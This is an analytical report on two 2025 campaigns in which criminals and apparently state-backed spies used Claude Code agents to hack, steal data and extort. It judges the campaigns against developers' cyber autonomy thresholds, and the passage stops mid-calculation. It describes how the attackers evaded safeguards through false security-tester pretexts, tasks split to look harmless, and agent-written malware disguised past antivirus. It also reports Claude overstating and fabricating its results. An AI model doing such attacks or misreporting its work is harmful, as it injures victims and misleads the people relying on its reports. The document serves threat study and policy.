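# The AI-orchestrated hacking and extortion campaigns of 2025, judged against autonomy thresholds

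## What is an autonomy threshold, and how does an intrusion proceed?

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported two hacking campaigns in which its coding agent, Claude Code, did much of the work of breaking into computer networks. In the first, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, a criminal ran a data-theft and extortion operation that potentially affected at least 17 organisations. Anthropic disclosed it in August in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The second, GTG-1002, was an espionage operation against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November.

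By the time of the 2025 campaigns, Anthropic and several other developers had defined levels of dangerous ability in writing and promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached them. The campaigns raise the question of whether an AI that does most of the work of a real attack has reached one of those levels.

An autonomy threshold is a level of this kind defined by how much an AI can do without people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared its members' cyber thresholds in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found two recurring ideas. One is AI help that lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks. The other is an AI system that carries out every stage of an attack without human intervention. Whether a real case fits the second description depends on what the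 stages are and what counts as intervention.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

Harrow Freight is an invented company with 300 employees, a warehouse and an online booking system. An attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which of Harrow's machines can be reached from the internet and what software they run. One is the gateway office staff use to log in from home, and Harrow has not installed the latest security fix for it.

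The attacker next gains initial access, a foothold on one computer, through the flaw in the gateway or with a password that an employee reused elsewhere. This foothold often comes with no more rights than an ordinary clerk has. Much of the work after that involves credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open other systems. The attacker collects whatever credentials the first machine holds, tries each one to learn what it unlocks, and looks for one that belongs to an administrator. An administrator's credential lets the attacker start lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, here the file server and then the payroll database. Many attackers also leave themselves a way back in, in case Harrow closes the gateway.

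Finally, the attacker searches the servers for valuable material and copies it out of the network, which security specialists call exfiltration. A spy then reads the material in secret, while a criminal writes to Harrow's directors to demand payment.

Specialists call the whole sequence the kill chain. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, divides it more finely, into 14 tactics. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), matched a year of misuse of Claude to this scheme. A break anywhere in the chain can end the attack. If an AI gets through Harrow's gateway but cannot find its way to the payroll database, it cannot steal the payroll. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to look for the bottlenecks that hold most attackers back and to ask whether a model removes them.

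Software did much of this work long before language models existed. Scanners search large parts of the internet for outdated systems, password crackers guess by brute force, and exploitation frameworks package known attacks for reuse. The Frontier Model Forum recommends studying historical precedents such as the Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya, malicious code that spread through company networks in 2017. Both copied themselves from machine to machine without a human directing them, so even lateral movement has been automated for decades. According to Anthropic, the operators of the espionage campaign still relied overwhelmingly on open-source scanners, password crackers and similar utilities.

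The old tools lacked judgment about the particular network they were attacking. A worm follows rules that its author fixed in advance. A scanner produces ten thousand lines of output, which somebody then has to read, notice that Harrow's gateway matters and its printer does not, and decide what to try. Language models can take over some of that reading and choosing. Parts of most attacks were already automated, so calling an attack "automated" does not show whether it met an autonomy threshold.

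The criminal's last step can take two forms. In classic ransomware, the attacker encrypts the victim's files and sells back the key. Harrow's lorries stop because nobody can open the booking system, but a company with good backups may be able to restore its files and refuse to pay. In data extortion, the attacker copies the files and threatens to publish them. The booking system keeps running, but backups don't help, and if Harrow paid, it would have only the attacker's word that the copies were gone. Criminals often combine the two, but Anthropic reported that the operator of the extortion campaign threatened exposure "rather than encrypting systems". A later Anthropic report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), described data theft for sale and extortion as an existing criminal trade that AI had enlarged. The difference matters for thresholds because some developers define theirs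 in terms of destructive or disruptive attacks, and a theft that leaves every machine working fits that wording less easily.

### Models that advise and models that act

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Suppose an attacker asks one how to get from Harrow's gateway to its payroll database. Any answer will be a few paragraphs of text. The attacker still has to understand them, type the commands and interpret the output.

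An agent removes much of that labour. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives it tools such as a command line or a browser. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This loop continues until the task is finished, the model gets stuck or a person steps in.

Claude Code is a coding agent that works in the terminal, the text window where programmers run commands. It can read files, write code and run it. The terminal is not limited to programming, so an agent that can use it to run a company's software tests can also use it to run a network scanner.

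Scaffolds vary widely in complexity. The criminal in the extortion campaign gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which the agent consults at every turn. The spies built a larger scaffold, which Anthropic described as a framework that broke each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to separate instances of Claude, recorded progress and moved the operation from one stage to the next. Guru and colleagues concluded that this orchestration, far more than the number of techniques involved, set the espionage group apart from other misusers of Claude. This makes it hard to infer a model's ability from an incident. If the scaffold kept track of the attack and chose the order of the stages, the result depended on that engineering as well as the model, and another user of the same model might have achieved much less.

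Anthropic distinguished between advising and acting in both of its 2025 reports, and placed both campaigns at least partly in the acting category. The two roles can overlap. In the extortion campaign, Anthropic wrote, the AI served as "both a technical consultant and active operator". The amount of human supervision over an acting model also varies. Harrow's attacker might approve every command, or he might just name the company and come back the next day. The most important arrangement here is between these extremes. The agent works alone for hours, then stops at a decision gate, where a person must approve the next stage.

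If a person picks Harrow as the target, approves the break-in after reading the agent's findings, and approves the list of files to take, while the AI does everything else, it is unclear whether the AI carried out the attack end to end. The AI did the work at every stage, but the attack would have stopped twice without a person's consent. Developers have not settled the question. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' shared threshold in one place as attacks "without human intervention" and in another as "fully, or mostly, automated" attacks with minimal intervention. An attack with three short human decisions could meet the second description but not the first.

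### Safety frameworks and usage policies

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

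To set a threshold, a developer first writes a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could use an AI to do very great damage. It then works out what the AI would have to be able to do for that to happen, and this ability becomes the threshold. Before release, the developer tests the AI model for the ability, sometimes in a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent can attack without hurting anyone. If the tests suggest that the model has reached the threshold, the developer has to put the promised safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them even during development.

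Anthropic started the practice in September 2023. The first version of its policy paired levels of capability with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not supply them in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The version in force during both campaigns, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), took effect on 14 May 2025. It opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

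OpenAI's equivalent of "catastrophic" is "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ransom demands in the extortion campaign occasionally exceeded $500,000, and 17 demands of exactly that size would total $8.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of $100 billion. A breach costs more than the ransom, but the other losses would have to be enormous to close that gap. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Even so, it lists "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations" among the examples for its lowest cyber tier.

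Crime below the threshold falls under a separate document, the usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do. The developer monitors its service for violations and closes the accounts of violators. OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts potentially catastrophic capabilities and separate platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor use and take enforcement action. The February 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly confines the policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. A later copy has the same sentence. Developers can also reassign a risk. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left it partly to restrictions on political use and to investigations of misuse.

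A sensible argument for this arrangement is that a ban affects one customer, whereas the safeguards behind a threshold can burden everyone who uses the model, including security staff who want to scan Harrow's gateway before a criminal does. OpenAI also justified its high threshold by saying that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size. So when Anthropic found the extortion campaign, it responded as it usually does to a breach of its rules, by banning the accounts and building new ways to detect similar behaviour.

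The weakness is that a thousand thefts the size of Harrow's could do enormous damage without any one of them being a catastrophe. OpenAI describes the danger behind its High cyber threshold as growth in the volume of existing attacks. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to count such accumulated harm as an open question. Thresholds could consider the uplift that one attacker gets, meaning how much more he achieves with the model than without it, or the combined effect of many novices getting a little uplift each. Banning a person's account does not settle this, because the question is about the model.

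### What a developer can see

Almost everything publicly known about how the AI behaved in the two campaigns originated in threat-intelligence reports, in which a developer describes misuse it found on its own service. The developer is unusually well placed in one respect, because it can see what goes into and out of the model. If an attacker uses Claude Code against Harrow, Anthropic's model receives both the attacker's instructions and the output from Harrow's machines, which the agent needs to choose its next command. Anthropic can also study the timing and volume of this traffic. It argued from such patterns that the AI was working largely by itself in the espionage campaign, since requests at peak arrived at a sustained rate of several operations per second, faster than a person can type, and far more data went into the model than text came out.

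The spies posed as staff of legitimate security firms and split their attacks into tasks that looked harmless one at a time, such as checking whether a password works. After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days mapping its extent and banning accounts as it identified them.

Much else happens that Anthropic cannot see, because, as it wrote, "our visibility is limited to Claude usage". If Harrow's attacker bought his first password from another criminal, ran a scanner in a separate window or put half his questions to a rival company's model, Anthropic would have no direct record of it. It also would not know how long he spent reading and planning between messages, which complicates any estimate of how the work was divided between human and machine. It could see Harrow's network only through the text the agent brought back.

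That text is not always true. Anthropic found that in the espionage campaign, Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes made them up, claiming credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. If the log includes a claim by the model to have the administrator's password, that is poor evidence that anyone ever had it. Investigators have to check Harrow's own server records or search for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders can use to recognise the same attack.

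## What did the AI do in the data-extortion campaign?

The extortion campaign had victims in more than one country. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic listed healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution, which have little in common. Anthropic called the targeting opportunistic, meaning that the operator went after organisations that turned up in scans of internet-facing machines and in searches of public information. The stolen data included social security numbers, bank account details, patient records and export-controlled defence documents.

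### How large was the campaign?

The count of 17 victims may include organisations that were targeted but lost nothing. In its full report, Anthropic described the campaign as "potentially affecting at least 17 distinct organizations". In a shorter post published alongside it, Anthropic wrote that the criminal "targeted" at least 17, and The Japan Times reported that the scheme had "impacted" them. Anthropic did not report how many of the organisations lost data, how many received a ransom note, or how many of their networks the operator fully controlled.

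The demands in the notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and were occasionally higher. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. It also did not name the victims, and it gave technical indicators of the attack to partners and authorities instead of publishing them in the case study, so an outsider would find it hard to match the account to a breach reported elsewhere.

The reported dates also differ slightly. In August, Anthropic wrote that the 17 organisations had been hit "in just the last month", which would mean about one new victim every two days. The Hacker News (2025) put the activity in July. In November, Anthropic wrote that it had identified the case in June. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, later gave a rougher date that fits either month. At a security conference in April 2026, he said the company discovered a Russian cybercriminal's extortion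 operation, apparently this one, two months after a simpler ransomware case in the spring of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026).

The discrepancy matters because Anthropic also wrote that it banned the accounts "as soon as we discovered this operation". If it discovered the operation in June, the attacks through those accounts should have stopped then, and "the last month" cannot mean the month before the report came out in late August. Anthropic may have written the case study early in the summer and published it later, or the November date may be a mistake. Either way, the only basis for the pace of 17 victims in a month is the phrase "the last month", and Anthropic did not say how long the whole campaign lasted.

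### What the operator supplied

The operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. The agent's standing instructions were in CLAUDE.md, a file programmers normally use to tell it how they like their code written. According to Anthropic, this file contained a false claim that the operator was testing networks under official support contracts. It also contained detailed attack methods and a scheme for prioritizing targets.

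The file was a substantial contribution, though Anthropic played it down, calling it "simply a preferential guide" and stressing how many decisions it left to the AI. Someone who can write down detailed attack methods and rank targets already knows a good deal about breaking into networks, unless an AI wrote the file too, which Anthropic did not address. In its shorter post, Anthropic called the criminal "sophisticated". Klein told the news site The Verge, as quoted in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, that one sophisticated person using agents could now do work that might have needed a team of them. On that account, Claude Code mainly saved the criminal labour, and the campaign is weaker evidence that it could turn a beginner into a capable intruder.

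Anthropic published several sample texts with the case study, including an instruction file, a summary of a working session, an analysis of a hacked organisation and a ransom note. It labelled all of them simulated. Its investigators wrote the ransom note, for example, after analysing files from the real operation. The samples indicate the kind of material the investigators found, but they are not quotations from the criminal or Claude.

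In the simulated session summary, the aim is to break into a company "using supplied access details", and the operator has disabled confirmations. If the real sessions were like this, the operator already had a way into at least some of the networks before the agent started work, and the agent ran its commands without waiting for a person to approve each one.

### From the scan to the ransom note

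The agent began by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, gateways like the one Harrow Freight's staff use to log in from home. It also wrote programs that collected information about exposed systems and sorted the results by country and type of technology. The operator supplied the scheme for ranking what it found. Anthropic reported that the agent found vulnerable systems "with high success rates" but gave no rate. It is less clear who picked the victims. Anthropic credited the AI with targeting decisions in general terms but gave no example of it choosing an organisation by itself. The simulated analysis lists several companies as abandoned targets but does not show whether the operator or the agent abandoned them.

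Anthropic did not make clear whether the agent broke through the weak gateways as well as finding them. This matters for any claim that the agent carried out the attack from end to end. The Hacker News described the scan as leading straight to initial access. But most of the examples in Anthropic's section on "Initial access and credential exploitation" concern an attacker who is already inside. In November Anthropic wrote that the intrusions began "with compromised VPNs for internal access", without saying who had compromised them. The agent may have done it, or the operator may have bought or stolen the logins.

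The division of labour is easier to see inside the networks. The agent mapped the machines, identified important ones, such as the servers that manage staff accounts and those that hold databases, and extracted several sets of credentials. Anthropic also credited it with working out how best to penetrate each network, which involved making decisions, though the operator's file supplied preferred techniques. Yet Anthropic summed up the AI's role at this stage as "direct operational support during live intrusions", including "guidance" on gaining higher privileges and on lateral movement. This wording suggests that a person was present for at least part of the work and acted on the AI's advice, while the agent ran other steps itself.

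The agent also wrote malware, first disguised versions of an existing tunnelling tool, which carries an attacker's traffic in and out of a network, and then a new program for a similar purpose. When early versions failed to get past Windows' built-in antivirus software, the agent came up with further ways to hide them. The operator also used it to disguise malicious programs as Microsoft's own tools. Anthropic did not say whose idea the Microsoft disguise was, or whether the agent noticed the failures itself or the operator reported them.

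The agent then extracted data from multiple organisations and sorted thousands of records, including identity details, addresses, financial information and medical records, so that the criminal could make money from them. According to Anthropic, it also decided which data to take. The simulated analysis includes specific requests, such as locating financial systems and obtaining citizens' records. If the real operator made similar requests, the agent chose which files satisfied a person's order.

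The pricing of ransoms is the most unusual part of the account. Anthropic reported that Claude analysed stolen financial data to work out how much to demand from each victim. Claude then drafted notes that cited the victim's exact finances and number of employees, and made threats based on the regulations of its industry. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that rose over time, and appeared on the victim's machines at start-up. In a conventional gang, someone with business skills would do this work, which requires reading financial records more than hacking.

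Claude also drew up what Anthropic called "profit plans" for the victims, which set out several ways to make money from one theft: blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or blackmailing individuals whose details were in it. Anthropic did not say who chose among these options. The simulated analysis of a hacked organisation includes recommendations for negotiating, with a sum, a time limit and a promise to delete the data after payment, which suggests that Claude advised on this too. But Anthropic did not report any actual negotiation, payment or sale of data, so the AI's part in anything that followed the ransom notes is unknown.

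### Did the AI run the operation?

Anthropic made its strongest claims about autonomy in August, when it wrote that the AI made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as how to penetrate networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. According to OODA Loop, Klein went further in his interview with The Verge, saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

Less than three months later, Anthropic had changed its emphasis. It introduced the espionage campaign as a significant escalation from the extortion case, in which it said "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations". It repeated the point in the post announcing the November report.

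Anthropic's name for the extortion campaign, "vibe hacking", suggested human involvement. The term was modelled on "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what they want and an AI writes the code. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, a paper from July 2025, used "vibe hacking" for interactive work in which a person delegates tedious tasks to a model, and distinguished it from prototypes that hack autonomously. The paper also described it as a safety feature that vibe hacking "keeps the human in the loop". Anthropic's August definition instead applied the term to coding agents that actively execute operations on victims' networks, and did not specify how closely a person supervises them.

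Separating coverage from direction resolves most of the conflict. Coverage is how many of the attack stages the AI worked on, and direction is who set its aims and told it when to go on. Suppose the operator gives the agent a working login for Harrow Freight and asks for the customer records. The agent maps the network, collects passwords and copies the files. The operator reads its summary, tells it to get the payroll database as well, and then asks what Harrow could afford. The agent reads the company's accounts, suggests $200,000 and drafts the extortion note. The AI has done hands-on work at every stage, with a person directing it throughout. Klein's phrase and the November phrase could both describe this attack.

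In September 2026, Anthropic described vibe hacking in much the same way. It wrote that operators set a general goal, such as using a particular credential or retrieving data from a set of targets, then let the AI assess the surroundings, write and run scripts, and keep going until it has finished. It added that very often the operator may not directly understand the network under attack. This makes having a human in the loop less reassuring, because a person who cannot follow what the agent is doing can still choose the target and stop the attack, but can hardly supervise the steps in between.

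The word "strategic" is harder to reconcile because it could refer to different kinds of decisions. A person directed the operation and presumably made at least some of the decisions about which victims to choose and whether to extort them. According to Anthropic's August account, the AI decided how to move through networks and how much ransom to demand. In a shorter post, Anthropic wrote more carefully that Claude "was allowed to make" such decisions, which means the operator delegated them and could presumably have taken them back.

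"End-to-end" is also a generous description of the stages the AI covered, since the operator may have supplied the first access and the account ends before any payment. Klein's later statements fit a narrower reading. SiliconANGLE reported that at the April 2026 conference he described the espionage campaign as the one in which "the human here has become the supervisor". In June 2026 Guru and colleagues, with Klein as a co-author, called that campaign novel because an AI agent autonomously chained together many stages, from reconnaissance to exfiltration. This would not have been novel if an agent had already run the whole extortion campaign by itself. The criminal, who worked with Claude Code and an instruction file, may simply have looked much more hands-on to Anthropic than he had in August once it could compare him with an operation that had a purpose-built framework.

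Anthropic did not publish how often the operator stepped in, which would settle how autonomously the agent worked. It later estimated the human share of the work in the espionage campaign, but for the extortion campaign it did not say how many instructions the operator gave per victim or how long the agent worked between them. In the simulated session summary, the operator demands immediate execution and a move to the next victim once the current one is finished, which suggests long stretches of unattended work. But the simulated analysis lists piecemeal requests, such as repairing a broken tool. The operator could have steered the agent every few minutes or once per victim, and both would fit what Anthropic published. The evidence supports a capable criminal directing an agent that did hands-on work at nearly every stage described, but not an attack that ran without him.

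## What did the AI do in the espionage campaign?

Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, when one of its automated systems for spotting misuse triggered a human investigation. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified at a hearing in December 2025 that this happened within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Because Anthropic banned accounts only as it identified them, some may have stayed in use for part of the ten-day investigation.

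### Targets and confirmed intrusions

The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of intrusions, which The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put at up to four, or about one target in eight. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by claiming that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, apparently confusing the number targeted with the number breached.

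Anthropic did not name any victims, but wrote in its November report that the confirmed ones included major technology corporations and government agencies. It told The Wall Street Journal that the attackers had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether they had tried. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that the attackers had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets", but did not explain which victims counted as critical infrastructure.

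Anthropic gave three main reasons for attributing the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group: technical evidence from the network that hid the attackers' access to Claude, a choice of targets that matched known Chinese interests, and the attackers' working hours. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the US of using cybersecurity to smear China.

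The operators' working hours are also weak evidence about how independent the AI was. According to CyberScoop, the usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the operators also took lunch breaks. If the AI could have worked for long without approval, a good deal of activity should have continued overnight. The office hours therefore suggest that it soon ran out of work when nobody was there to start the next task. But Anthropic did not publish the logs, and since the group only "mostly" kept these hours, the AI may have done some work unattended.

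### How the scaffold worked

The attackers built their scaffold before the attacks began. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and the part that took intensive human work. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button to start an attack.

Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, as it had in the extortion campaign. The attackers connected it to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model call outside programs. They set up a separate connection for each type of tool, such as a web browser, a command line on a machine equipped for security testing, and software that analyses code. According to Anthropic, the custom engineering went into joining these tools together. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

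If the target had been Harrow Freight, one instance of Claude might have been asked to list the services on Harrow's gateway, and another to check where a certain password worked. The scaffold used Claude's answers to write the next requests. The attackers posed as security testers and spread the work over many accounts.

The scaffold kept records between sessions, so an operation could stop and resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. It could also pursue several targets at once. Anthropic first wrote in its summary post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

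Outsiders can't tell how much of the planning Claude did, because Anthropic did not publish the code or the prompts. In one paragraph of the full report, Anthropic wrote that the scaffold used Claude as an "orchestration system" that divided attacks into tasks for other instances of Claude. In the next, it called Claude an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose own logic kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. These descriptions could both be true if one instance of Claude planned the tasks while ordinary code kept the records. But if programmers had fixed the sequence in advance, humans did the planning, even though none were present when the software followed it.

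### The six phases

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases and described what the AI and the people did in each. In the first phase, people did almost all the work of choosing targets. Operators specified an organisation or its network as a target, and the scaffold had Claude examine several targets in parallel.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude worked with very little guidance. It used a browser and other tools to list the targets' systems, study how they checked logins and look for possible weaknesses. It catalogued hundreds of services and kept a separate record for each target. In one network the attackers broke into, Claude mapped the internal layout and identified valuable systems, including databases. Mapping a network from the inside normally requires access to it, so the phases evidently overlapped. Claude then summarised its findings for the operators. Klein told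 CyberScoop that Claude did not start testing for ways in until a person had reviewed those findings.

The third phase was the search for a usable weakness. In an example from the full report, Claude scanned a target and found a flaw that let outsiders make the target's server send requests for them. It researched ways to exploit the flaw, wrote code to do so, and confirmed from the server's responses that the code would work. Claude then wrote a report, which a person read before approving the exploitation. Claude then used the code to gain a foothold and immediately began exploring the services inside.

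The operator could still refuse at this decision gate, but by then the agent had done most of the skilled work. At Harrow Freight, it would have found the weak gateway and confirmed that it could get through before anyone had to decide whether to go in.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials inside the network, tested them and used them to reach other systems. Guru and colleagues later described how the AI moved through a victim's cloud environment with stolen keys and changed its approach when it found unexpected infrastructure.

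Anthropic described the human role in this phase in two ways. In its overview, it wrote that people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, which suggests that Claude had to wait for approval before spreading at all. In its account of the phase, it wrote that people only reviewed the credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems". If only those systems needed approval, Claude could have moved between ordinary servers without asking anybody. It would also have had to judge which systems were sensitive, unless the operators had given it a rule.

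Anthropic reported that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. In an attack on one technology company, the attackers directed Claude to search databases, extract data, identify proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. In another example, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details and created a new account so the attackers could return. It downloaded the results, sorted them and wrote a summary. A person then approved the final choice of data to take.

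The approval came after a download, possibly because that download went only to an intermediate system. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the AI gathered and compressed tens of thousands of records for removal, but that a person directed the final download to the attacker's machine. In their account, people played a larger part in the theft than in the November summary post, where Anthropic wrote that data left "with minimal human supervision".

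Claude kept notes throughout the operation, and Anthropic counted this documentation as the sixth phase. The notes listed the services Claude had found, the credentials and data it had taken, and the progress of the attack, so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic reported evidence that the attackers handed their continuing access to additional teams once they had the intelligence they wanted, but it did not report what those teams did.

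### The decisions people kept

People kept four main decisions for themselves: which organisations to attack, whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials for further access (at least on sensitive systems), and which data to take and keep. In its summary post, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", which roughly matches the full report. These four decisions make up the lower figure, and the count rises to five or six if reviewing reconnaissance results and approving access to sensitive systems were separate decisions. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to work.

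"Campaign" in that estimate presumably means the attack on a single target, since Anthropic elsewhere described Claude running several campaigns at once. If all 30 attacks had run to the end, people would have faced 120 to 180 such decisions. Most of the attacks failed, so the real number was probably lower.

Operators also intervened in ways that a count of approvals may miss. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that people would tell Claude to continue or stop, but would also question a result that did not look right. Questioning a technical result takes some understanding of it, while approving a next step does not. The campaign is therefore limited evidence about novices, because the operators were skilled enough to have built the scaffold or worked closely with those who had.

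Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one operator. He was comparing workloads, and the notes that let one operator take over from another suggest that several people were involved in the campaign. Klein also estimated that the work would have taken about ten people, but told CyberScoop that it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

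The attackers may have kept the decision gates because they could not rely on the AI, or because they wanted to control the operation. Graham leaned towards the first explanation. He listed the approvals among the campaign's "critical limitations" and testified that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" to progress. Guru and colleagues leaned towards the second, at least for the gate on the final download, which they took as a sign that the operator had kept the consequential decisions and delegated the rest. An intelligence service might well keep those decisions even with a perfectly reliable agent, because a careless break-in at a foreign ministry could expose the whole operation.

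Anthropic did not report any attempt by the attackers to run the scaffold without the gates. The campaign is therefore good evidence of how much they delegated to the AI, but much weaker evidence of how much they could have delegated. If Claude could have chosen the next step correctly and the attackers simply wanted the final say, it was more capable than the division of labour suggests. But the attackers may have needed the gates because Claude would have gone wrong without them.

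### False results

The AI falsely reported working credentials and important discoveries, which is the best evidence that it could not have carried out the campaign alone. Graham testified that it also claimed to have succeeded when it had not. The operators therefore had to check its results, which took time and reduced the benefit of automation. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that human review was necessary because Claude exaggerated its access.

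Anthropic did not quantify these errors, and its descriptions of how often they occurred vary. In the full report, it wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". In the summary post, it used only the word "occasionally", while Graham testified that the models "frequently hallucinated". Anthropic also did not say whether false results caused any of the failed intrusions.

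A scaffold can make such errors worse, because it passes the result of one task to the next. Suppose an instance of Claude reports that it has Harrow's administrator password when it has only guessed one. If the scaffold stores this as a fact, later instances may waste hours planning around access they do not have. Repeated failed logins could also alert Harrow's security staff. A person could prevent both problems by checking the password first.

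Anthropic called the false results an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. That fairly describes the campaign, but some of the checking looks easy to automate. Software can check a password by trying to log in with it, and the attackers' scaffold already had tools for testing credentials and confirming that exploits worked. Judging whether a document is secret is harder because it requires knowing what is already public. A better scaffold might have removed some of the human checks even with the same model, though probably not all of them.

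### Anthropic's later risk score

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues gave the espionage group the maximum score of 100 on a risk scale they had developed for people who misuse Claude. They called it the highest-risk actor they had observed. The group had used 30 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, across 13 of the 14 tactics. The median account in their study used 16 techniques, but several low-risk actors used more than 30.

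They attributed the group's high score to its orchestration of the attack. This is a persuasive account of what was new. The catalogue lists individual techniques, such as logging in remotely with stolen credentials, but has no entry for an AI that chooses and combines them by itself. Two attackers could therefore have the same list of techniques even if one typed every command and the other left most of the work to an agent.

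The score gives up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how far the model and the way of accessing it could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Agentic tools such as Claude Code earn more points because they can automate actions, but the score does not measure autonomy. The published formula has no separate component for how long an agent worked alone or how often a person stepped in. A skilled state group that breaks into government agencies would score highly on skill and impact even if it supervised the AI closely. Skill alone does not explain the group's top rank, because the six highest-scoring actors stayed in the same order when the skill rating was removed.

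Guru and colleagues intended the scale to show defenders which cases deserve the most attention. It does not predict whether an attack will succeed. They added the components instead of multiplying them so that a worrying case would stay visible even when one component was missing or unclear, such as working malware with no known victim. The espionage group could therefore reach the maximum score even though most of its intrusions failed and people still approved the main steps.

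## What does "80 to 90 percent" measure?

The best-known number from the espionage campaign is Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work. Anthropic wrote in its full report that the AI "executed approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently", while people served in "strategic supervisory roles". It estimated the human share at "10 to 20 percent of total effort".

One figure is the AI's share of tactical work and the other is the human share of total effort, so they measure different things even though they add up to 100 percent. Total effort includes tactical work, such as scanning and testing passwords, plus planning, choosing and approving. Suppose a campaign took 100 hours, 60 of them tactical. If the AI did 85 percent of the tactical work and people did everything else, the AI would account for 51 hours and people for 49, or 49 percent of total effort. If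 people did all the non-tactical work, Anthropic's figures could both be right only if tactical work made up at least 89 percent of total effort (0.8 divided by 0.9). Perhaps it did, or perhaps Anthropic used the two phrases interchangeably.

In its summary post, Anthropic dropped the word "tactical" and wrote that the attackers had used AI to perform "80-90% of the campaign". Much of the press followed this broader version. Fortune (2025) reported the figure as a share of the work done in the attack, and The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of the work required. The headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) used only the top of the range and presented it as a degree of autonomy instead of a share of work. Dan Tentler, founder of the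 security firm Phobos Group, asked Ars Technica why the models gave these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time", as if the figure were a success rate. But an agent can do 90 percent of the work in an attack that fails, as most of these did.

Anthropic based its estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". It did not publish a formula or the underlying counts, or define the unit of work. It also did not explain who did the remaining 10 to 20 percent of the tactical work. If people only supervised, the AI should have done all the tactical work. People checking Claude's false results may account for some of the remainder.

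### The two timed examples

The full report contains two examples with times attached. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it, breaking in and exploring, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. These times are enough for a simple calculation:

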